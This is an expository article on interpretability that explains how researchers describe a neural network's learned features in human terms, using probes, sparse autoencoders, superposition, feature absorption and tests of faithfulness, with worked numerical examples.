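# Translating a Model's Learned Features into Human Concepts

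## Learned features and the words people have for them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters until the network does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. During training, the network comes to compute intermediate quantities that nobody specified, called learned features. Some match categories people already have words for, but many match only roughly or not at all. Translating learned features into human concepts means describing them in words, sentences or other expressions that a person can understand and that are true of what the network computes.

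Translating learned features into human concepts is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form to work on image classifiers. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of one such network, AlexNet, and found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers inspected the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. These features were easy to label because people already had names for them, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees that other features will have names too.

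### From an input to a list of numbers

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given network input is the activation at that layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each class. People want to translate the lists in between into human concepts.

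Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy split into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's illustration, the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33.

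Nearly all current language models are transformers, which an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), explains step by step. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of *d* numbers (512 in the original transformer) that forms one row of a large matrix. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, 12 in a small model and 96 in the largest GPT-3. Every block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer, which processes each token's list separately. Each layer computes an output of length *d* and adds it to the list. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Low in the stack it mostly represents the current token, and near the top it mostly represents the next token, because the model is trained to predict it.

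After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by the unembedding matrix to get one score per token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The unembedding matrix is often the transpose of the embedding matrix, so the same learned numbers are used to turn tokens into lists and lists back into tokens. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final scores can be split into separate contributions from each component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The stream also has the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the unembedding matrix at an intermediate layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, describes how this gives every token a score that can be used to find the tokens most closely aligned with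 the intermediate activation.

### Neurons and directions

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour).

The simplest candidate is a neuron, which is one number in the list. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the term for numbers that come straight out of an element-by-element nonlinear function, because these are more likely to have a meaning of their own. In a purely linear stage, one could rotate all the activations and have the next matrix rotate them back without changing the output, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. A nonlinear function that treats each coordinate separately removes that freedom,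 though it does not guarantee that individual coordinates are meaningful.

A direction is more flexible. In an invented layer with only two neurons, the network might represent "this text is French" along the direction **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and "this text is legal" along **w** = (0.8, −0.6). The reading along a direction is its dot product with the activation, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For a French recipe with activation (3, 4), the reading along **v** is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

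| Input | Activation | Reading along **v** (French) | Reading along **w** (legal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| English contract | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |
| French contract | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |

Neither neuron alone shows whether a text is French. The first is higher for the English contract than for the French recipe, and the second falls from 4 to 1 when the French text becomes a contract, though the text is just as French. The directions separate the two properties. They can also be used to change an activation. Adding 2**v** to the English contract's activation gives (5.2, −1.4), which raises the French reading from 0 to 2 and leaves the legal reading at 5. Making a change like this and then checking the model's output is one way to test whether a direction matters to the computation.

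The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) organizes the evidence for it. In the best-known illustration, the step from the embedding of "king" to that of "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". One set of word embeddings solved 75% of such analogy puzzles in one test, but under 30% on a larger benchmark. Plenty of evidence shows that some features are directions, but not all are, since language models place the days of the week around a circle. A result for one feature, layer and model may not hold for another.

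Storing a feature and reading it out may also require different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost at right angles. For example, if a network stores a feature along (1, 0.01), reading it out with (0, 100) gives exactly 1, although the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. This requires a very long reading vector, and it can't happen if both vectors must have lengths close to 1. Still, "the direction for French" may refer to either of two directions, and a translation should make clear which one it describes.

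### Probes, autoencoders and sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a concept somebody already has. Researchers gather inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not, record the activations at some layer, and fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the linear version, which looks for a vector **c** and a constant *b* such that **a** · **c** + *b* separates the groups, where **a** is the activation. The vector **c** then serves as the concept's direction. The choice of concept can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for whether the piece was "mine"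 or "yours", from the side of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The activations had contained the information all along, but the first probes used the wrong pair of concepts to look for it. Even a probe that works shows only that an activation contains the information, not whether the network uses it.

Training an autoencoder does not require choosing a concept first. The network learns to reproduce its own input through an intermediate code. An encoder turns the input **x** into a code **z**, a decoder turns **z** into a reconstruction **x̂**, and training reduces the squared difference between **x̂** and **x**. If the code is much shorter than the input, the autoencoder has to compress, and it keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this use to principal component analysis, the standard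 method for summarising many columns of data in a few. Compression does not by itself make the entries of the code easy to name.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead allows a code much longer than its input, but only a few entries may be non-zero at once. The rationale is that a whole body of text involves a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence involves few. Training keeps the code sparse either by penalizing the size of its entries or by keeping only the *K* largest. The decoder is a dictionary that holds one direction per entry, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its entry, plus a constant. With **v** and **w** in its dictionary, an SAE could write the French contract's (7, 1) as 5**v** + 5**w** and leave every other entry at zero. The dictionary can be longer than the activation because networks seem to represent more features than they have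 dimensions, which is called superposition.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They aimed for 80 or 160 active entries per token, so in the sparsest case only about one entry in 800 is active. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it is exact. They also replaced the real activations with the reconstructions and checked how well the model still predicted text. Allowing more active entries barely changed the FVE but generally improved the predictions, so an error that is small by FVE can still affect the model's predictions a good deal.

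An SAE produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Finding that concept is the translation problem, and they treat it as separate from training the SAE.

### The case where the key exists

Some features translate exactly. Engineers rarely give a model tabular data as people recorded it. They standardize a numerical column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and they turn a column of categories into "one-hot" columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that most users need these steps reversed. Suppose the cars in a table average 150 horsepower with a standard deviation of 40. A model-ready value of 1.5 then means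 150 + 1.5 × 40 = 210 horsepower. If the colour columns are red, blue and white, in that order, then (0, 1, 0) means blue. The translation is exact because engineers chose the transformation, it has an inverse, and somebody kept the constants.

Problems arise when any one of those conditions is missing, even with features that people designed. A patient's pulse signal cannot be recovered from the average pulse. Zytek and colleagues found that clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery often wanted the signal itself, so the remedy was to keep a link from the feature to the raw data. When software fills a gap in a satellite's readings with an estimate, no formula can later distinguish the estimate from a measurement unless someone flagged it. A less exact translation is sometimes more useful. *Pyreal* (2023), on a software framework for explaining models, gives the example of converting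 a latitude of 37.7 and a longitude of −122.5 to "Oceanview (San Francisco)", which gives a house hunter a familiar name but omits the exact location.

An exact and readable label can still leave people puzzled about why a feature affects the model's output. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who used a risk score to help screen reports of child abuse. The score came from a simple linear model with more than 400 hand-made features, all described in plain language, yet the features caused most of the confusion and distrust. Some of this came from wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". But one expert understood that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score, and could not see why that would be protective.

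A learned feature has no key in which to look up its meaning, as we could look up (0, 1, 0) and find "blue". Anyone with the model's parameters can write down how to compute entry 4,117 of an SAE from the input, but the formula runs through millions of other numbers that have no names either. Researchers therefore infer a feature's meaning from which inputs activate it and what changes in the output when they alter it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys a method in which a second language model receives the text fragments that activate a neuron most strongly and proposes a label, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", as a hypothesis about the neuron.

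### The parts of a translation

Every translation has a source feature, a mapping, a vocabulary and a reader. In the car example, the source is the standardized column, the mapping is the inverse formula, the vocabulary is horsepower, and the reader is anyone who knows cars. In the neuron example, the mapping is the procedure that leads from activating texts to a phrase. Any step of this procedure can go wrong, so researchers need to check its faithfulness, which is the degree to which the result is true of the model.

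How useful a feature's description is depends on who reads it. Zytek and colleagues call a feature readable when its description uses vocabulary its users share, so "cm" is readable and "x12" is not. Developers usually want features as the model uses them, while a social worker needs them described in terms of families and children. The same label may suit an interpretability researcher but be useless to a doctor.

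The rest depends heavily on the choice of vocabulary, and there are five main kinds:

- A fixed list of named concepts limits every label to something researchers thought of beforehand, and so, as Feldhus and Kopf point out, it can miss whatever is new in the model.
- Free text about a feature lets a person or a language model describe in a sentence what activates it.
- The model's own word list turns an activation into a ranking of tokens.
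- Free text about a whole activation comes from a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe such lists of numbers in prose.
- A newly coined word, or neologism, names a concept that existing words do not capture.

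## Why a learned feature may have no human name

There are four common reasons why a learned feature may have no human name. First, the network may store several concepts in the unit the researcher is studying, in which case the researcher can look at other units. Second, the tool that divided the activations into features may have divided them in an arbitrary place. Researchers can check or replace the tool before naming the feature, because a name is wasted on a feature that disappears when the same tool is trained again. Third, the feature may respond to something in the input that people cannot perceive, in which case researchers can change how the network is trained. Fourth, people may be able to perceive what the feature responds to but have never formed the concept, in which case they can be taught it.

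### Several concepts in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this in networks small enough to understand completely.

The invented layer with two neurons held "French" and "legal" at right angles, which uses up both dimensions. To fit a third feature, "about cooking", a network can spread the three directions evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart. For example, French could lie along (0.5, 0.87), legal along (−1, 0) and cooking along (0.5, −0.87). The next layer takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

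| Features of the text | Activation | Readings (French, legal, cooking) | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French, legal | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, legal, cooking | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text has only one of the three features, that feature's reading is accurate. With two, both readings fall to half strength, and with all three, every reading falls to zero. The effect of this interference depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of the features have more than one. If each occurs in half of all texts, that share rises to 57%. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

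The first neuron has an activation of 0.5 for a French text and 0.5 for a text about cooking. The texts that activate it therefore include both French news and English recipes. No single word describes this mix, even though "French" and "cooking" each name one of the two concepts.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final step of setting negatives to zero never stored more features than it had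 dimensions, because any positive or negative dot product between two directions causes errors. Setting negatives to zero makes negative dot products harmless as long as only one feature is active, as in the first row of the table.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so there is plenty of room for superposition. Still, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Crowding may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which such neurons arose from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparsity.

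When single neurons mix several concepts, researchers can solve the problem by naming directions instead of neurons. Finding the right directions takes a tool such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can itself create features that have no human name.

### Features that the tool created

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs discovered the model's own features, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched their entries as well as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its match pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in both the encoder and the decoder. The two SAEs shared 42% of their entries in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary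 of 131,000 entries. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a given SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar entry.

Later work makes this look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 entries. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even four times as many. Unstable entries mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. Even after longer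 training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of entries were still unstable.

These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test was looser, since it compared only decoder directions. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of all features reappear when the random seed changes.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. When features share a two-dimensional plane, an SAE may recover the plane but represent it with arbitrary axes that differ between runs. To test whether this could explain the instability, they made artificial data in which some features shared such a plane. SAEs recovered the features outside the plane almost perfectly in every run, but a given entry inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, a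 name should describe the plane as a whole. They did not show that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

Several methods can make entries more stable. An older type of SAE, which penalizes the size of entries instead of keeping the *K* largest, had almost no unstable entries in the GPT-2 experiment, but it rebuilt the activations less well. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a constraint tying each entry's encoder to its decoder improves agreement between seeds. Researchers can also train several SAEs and keep the entries that recur.

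A second defect is that training for sparsity can leave gaps in what a feature covers. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Representing "short" should then take two active entries. But the SAE can use just one if the "short" entry's direction also contains the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" entry stays off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, so training favours this solution. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the training loss when one feature always implies another.

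Chanin and colleagues then found this case in the language model Gemma 2 2B. An entry that looked like a detector of words starting with S did not activate on "short", but a "short" entry did. Switching off the "short" entry made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that entry, switching it off had no significant effect. So the model did represent the first letter of "short", but the dictionary's main entry for S failed to capture it. Anyone who labelled that main entry "starts with S" would miss an exception that no person would think of. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

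The same pressure can also merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and they derive when it pays. Let *k* be the number of fruits present in an input, α the size of the part that distinguishes each fruit from fruit in general, and λ the penalty for each active entry. Separate entries for apple, banana and so on cost λ*k* and make no error. A single "fruit" entry costs only λ, but it loses the differences, which adds an error of α²*k*. The single entry is cheaper when

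λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1).

With α = 0.5, the switch happens at λ = 0.5 for two fruits and at about 0.33 for four. Researchers choose λ when they train the SAE, so whether a dictionary has an entry for "apple" can depend on that choice as well as on the model. The formula compares only these two pure strategies, but real dictionaries often mix them.

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can make absorption worse. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared over 200 SAEs and found that absorption increased in every type as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed this type to address the problem. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 entries, they had found that an entry for female words stopped responding to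 "Lily" because another entry had come to represent that name. The Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and training requires each smaller one to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the early entries must cover general concepts without relying on later, more specific ones. This reduces such gaps but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that much of this instability comes from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. The paper assumes that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features. It proves that if these features occur in enough combinations, the decomposition is essentially unique: any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many entries for some input. It also proves that larger dictionaries should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the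 most common.

In two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a match in each of five larger ones, up to 131,072 entries. Sparse autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while dictionaries made by principal component analysis mostly shared almost none. Some general features that vanished as the dictionary grew came back when it grew further. One entry in a small dictionary had no human name only because the dictionary was too small. It responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise, which had separate entries in the largest dictionary.

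These results are encouraging but not conclusive for language models. Most of the evidence for absorption comes from activations at single tokens, and a match between two directions doesn't show that an entry is active on every input where it should be. It is reasonable to distrust a name for an SAE feature until the feature has reappeared under another seed and somebody has looked for exceptions to the name.

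### Signals that people do not perceive

Some features are stable and useful to the network but respond to patterns that people can't see. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these examples, which many researchers regarded as malfunctions, often exploit real patterns in the data.

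For a task with two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature can be defined as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but an invisible change can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor patterns that people recognize, such as a tail or an ear, over other equally predictive ones.

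To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, changed the pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures looked wrongly labelled, with an obvious dog marked "cat", for example. A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63% of normal, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training. In a harder version, all photographs from the same class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible content would learn the wrong answers. A classifier trained on this version still got 44% right. The invisible changes must have carried patterns that also occur in normal photographs.

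Later work has narrowed the conclusion without overturning the experiment. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, these features have at least approximate names. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful for methods that learn from images without labels, so they may be specific to training on labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that both kinds could exist.

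If a feature responds to a texture that people cannot see but that usually accompanies dogs, the label "dog" is readable and often predicts when the feature is active, but it misdescribes what the network detects. Better wording does not solve this problem. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that whether an explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model depends on how the model was trained. One remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause as much error as possible. Non-robust features no longer help it classify these images, so it relies on them less.

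### Concepts that people have not formed

People may have no name for a learned feature because they lack the category, even when they can see all the evidence. A chess player sees the whole board, but a chess program may group positions in a way that no player has thought of, as researchers have reported for AlphaZero. Elhage and colleagues similarly avoid defining features as concepts people understand, because people might not at first recognize an important chemical structure if AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, discovered one.

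In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose new words for the concepts people need to learn. They say a useful word must be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information.

It is hard to show that a feature is a new concept, because the other three problems also produce features that nobody can name. The case would be convincing if the feature reappeared across training runs, did not split into familiar parts, and responded to something people can learn to recognize. The last condition is the strongest evidence, because people who learn to sort new examples correctly have acquired the concept, even if it has no established name.

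### The argument that the gap is small

Two hypotheses suggest that networks and people should end up with similar concepts. The Platonic representation hypothesis, from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are records of the same world.
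2. The more tasks a network must do well, the fewer ways there are of representing the world that serve all of them.
3. Larger networks are better able to find one of these representations.
4. Training tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.
5. So as networks grow and take on more tasks, their representations become more alike.

Huh and colleagues support the conclusion by comparing which inputs different networks treat as similar. As vision and language models get larger, the pictures closest to a given picture in the vision model increasingly match the captions closest to its caption in the language model. The overlap was modest, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether this reflects strong alignment with noise or weak alignment.

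The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, makes a stronger claim about people. Its first premise is that the world can be summarized. A gas has countless molecules, for example, but its effects at a distance depend on little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. The second premise is that many kinds of learning system will find roughly the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. Huh and colleagues' argument also needs something like the third premise to support any conclusion about human names, because networks could agree with one another and still differ from people. Non-robust features may be an example of such a difference. Adversarial changes made for one network often cause errors in others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to different networks learning similar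 features that people can't see.

The evidence for convergence depends on what counts as agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it overwhelming but notes no consensus on what the models converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the similarity scores for chance and concludes that only local neighbourhoods converge. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove signs of wider convergence, so that question remains open. They add that sharing neighbours is one of the weakest forms of agreement, while the hypothesis claims one of the strongest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that broad relations between inputs do converge, but that the trend weakens under tests that require closer agreement on distances.

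Suppose a feature is active for horses and for cows seen at night. It might represent horses and activate for the cows by mistake, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at night". Philosophers call the problem of deciding between these readings the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot resolve it, because two networks with the same feature would match perfectly on either reading. A translator therefore can't tell from convergence which label is right.

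Even if networks converged completely, two of the four problems would remain. Rotating all of a network's activations preserves every distance between inputs but changes what each neuron responds to, so two networks can have identical distances and still have differently mixed neurons. Convergence would not remove the artifacts of SAEs either, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs learned different features even though they were trained on the same model. The atomic theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg is a better argument against those artifacts than convergence is. The convergence hypotheses are mainly relevant to unformed concepts. They apply to unperceived signals only if networks come to rely on the same evidence as people.

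*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision networks with human judgments of which objects are alike and found a gap between them. A network's size and design had essentially no effect on how closely it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly. The study tested the networks of 2022, so it is weak evidence about much larger models trained on both pictures and text.

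*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2024) compares how people and vision networks represent objects. When people pick the odd one out of three objects, a limited set of dimensions can account for their choices, and the study extracted comparable dimensions from the networks. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal, while the networks relied more on visual properties, such as colour or shape. Many of the networks' dimensions were easy to interpret, so much of this difference lies in how heavily people and networks weigh properties that already have names. But even the dimensions that looked human matched the human ones only approximately. An "animal" dimension that includes some non-animals may reflect a mixture of concepts, an artifact of the extraction or a category with unfamiliar boundaries,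 and the comparison alone cannot show which.

Training can close some of the gap. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a later study led by Muttenthaler, found that vision networks captured fine distinctions between similar objects better than the broad categories into which people sort them. The researchers fitted a model to human similarity judgments and used it to retrain the networks, which then agreed better with people at several levels of generality and also did better on a range of standard vision tasks. Retraining moves a network's concepts closer to ones that already have names, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what an existing network has learned, because it changes the network they set out to explain.

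## What a translation must preserve

A translation must use words in a sense the reader shares, and it must be true of the model in that sense. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as η-faithful if its output stays within a distance η of the circuit's output. By that standard, every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. Conversely, an invented story in plain English is readable but tells the reader nothing about the network.

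### Keeping the reader's meaning

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those of which all the sentences are true, and the sentences must be exactly those that are true of all the objects. A translation is sound if it preserves this pairing, so that the new sentence is true of the same objects as the old one. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum" ("one") is not, because "red" is true of a red numeral 0 and "unum" is false of it. Checking the translation only on red 1s would not reveal this error.

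The same paper extends this idea to a whole model. Suppose a model receives two yes-or-no features of an object and outputs 1 or 0. Someone proposes that the features mean "one" and "red" and that the output means "even". For a black numeral 0, the features are (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A reader who translates the features instead learns that the numeral is neither a one nor red. If the only numerals are 0 and 1, the reader concludes that it is a 0 and therefore even. The model is interpretable to this reader if, for every input, translating the output gives the same answer as translating the features and reasoning from them.

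Nobody can check every possible input to a realistic model. Even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Researchers therefore test a sample, and a translation that passes may still fail on inputs they did not try.

Many concepts are matters of degree, and for these Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose a condition on the direction of change. Suppose both the reader and the model give every object a score for "size". A score of 1.3 for an apple means nothing by itself. But if someone enlarges the apple and the reader's score goes up, the model's score must go up too. If it goes down, the model's "size" is not the reader's. In symbols, let *c*ₕ be the reader's score, *c* the model's score, and *g* any change that always raises the reader's score. The condition for every object *z* is

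*c*(*g*(*z*)) > *c*(*z*) whenever *c*ₕ(*g*(*z*)) > *c*ₕ(*z*).

How much the score changes doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether people measure in inches or centimetres. Researchers can take pairs of objects that the reader has ranked and check whether the model ranks them the same way, without having to enlarge an apple. The choice of pairs matters because if the larger apple in every pair is also the brighter one, a score that tracks brightness will pass as "size".

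The paper adds two conditions on how the model uses its concepts. First, a change to the input that doesn't affect any of the shared concepts must not change the output. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its size or roundness, so a model that relies only on those two concepts must still classify it as an apple. If the output changes, the model is using something that the named concepts leave out. Second, readers must be able to follow how the concepts combine, which they can't do with a rule that has a thousand conditions, even if they know every word in it.

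### Four grades of faithfulness

People who call a translation faithful may be making any of several claims about the model. The table lists four, roughly from weakest to strongest. In the formulas, **a** is the real activation, **ā** the average activation, and **â** the activation rebuilt from the translation alone.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The label predicts when the feature is active | The share of new inputs on which "the label applies" and "the feature is active" agree |
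| The translation holds enough information to rebuild the activation | FVE = 1 − Σ‖**a** − **â**‖² / Σ‖**a** − **ā**‖² |
| Changes have the effects the label implies | The share of changes, to the input or to the feature, whose results match what the label implies |
| The translated steps mirror the computation | Computing a step in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then reasoning |

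A label can do well on the weaker tests and still be wrong. In an invented example, a network sorts photographs of wolves and dogs, and one of its features is 1 when the photograph contains snow and 0 otherwise. A researcher who does not know this tests the label "wolf" for that feature on 100 photographs.

| | Snow (feature = 1) | No snow (feature = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 45 | 5 |
| Dog | 5 | 45 |

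The label matches the feature on the 45 wolves in snow and the 45 dogs without it, so it is right for 90% of the photographs. It also reconstructs the feature fairly well. The feature's average is 0.5, and guessing 0.5 every time gives a total squared error of 100 × 0.25 = 25. Someone who knows only which photographs show wolves would do best to guess 0.9 for each wolf and 0.1 for each dog, which reduces the error to 9 and gives an FVE of 1 − 9/25 = 0.64.

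The researcher then edits the snow out of the 45 snowy wolf photographs. The wolves remain, so the feature should stay at 1 if the label "wolf" is correct. But it drops to 0 in all 45, and the label's agreement with the feature across the 100 photographs falls from 90% to 45%. The label "snow" matches the feature in all 100 photographs, both before and after the edit.

We can't defend the label "wolf" by saying that the feature represents wolves and often makes mistakes. This is the disjunction problem again, as with the feature that was active for horses and for cows at night. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The paper argues that to call a response a mistake,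 we have to prefer a description that fits the network slightly less well, perhaps because it is simpler. Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer "wolf" here, because "snow" is just as simple and fits better.

The researcher can also change the feature instead of the photograph. Suppose that setting the feature to 1 for a photograph of a dog on bare grass makes the network answer "wolf". Then "snow" describes what activates the feature, and "wolf" describes its effect on the output. Both descriptions are true, but a label needs to make clear whether it describes what activates the feature or what the feature does to the output.

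Reconstruction does not test whether the words in a description have their usual meanings. If a verbalizer always wrote "Tuesday" for a snow feature, a reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the code and rebuild the feature perfectly.

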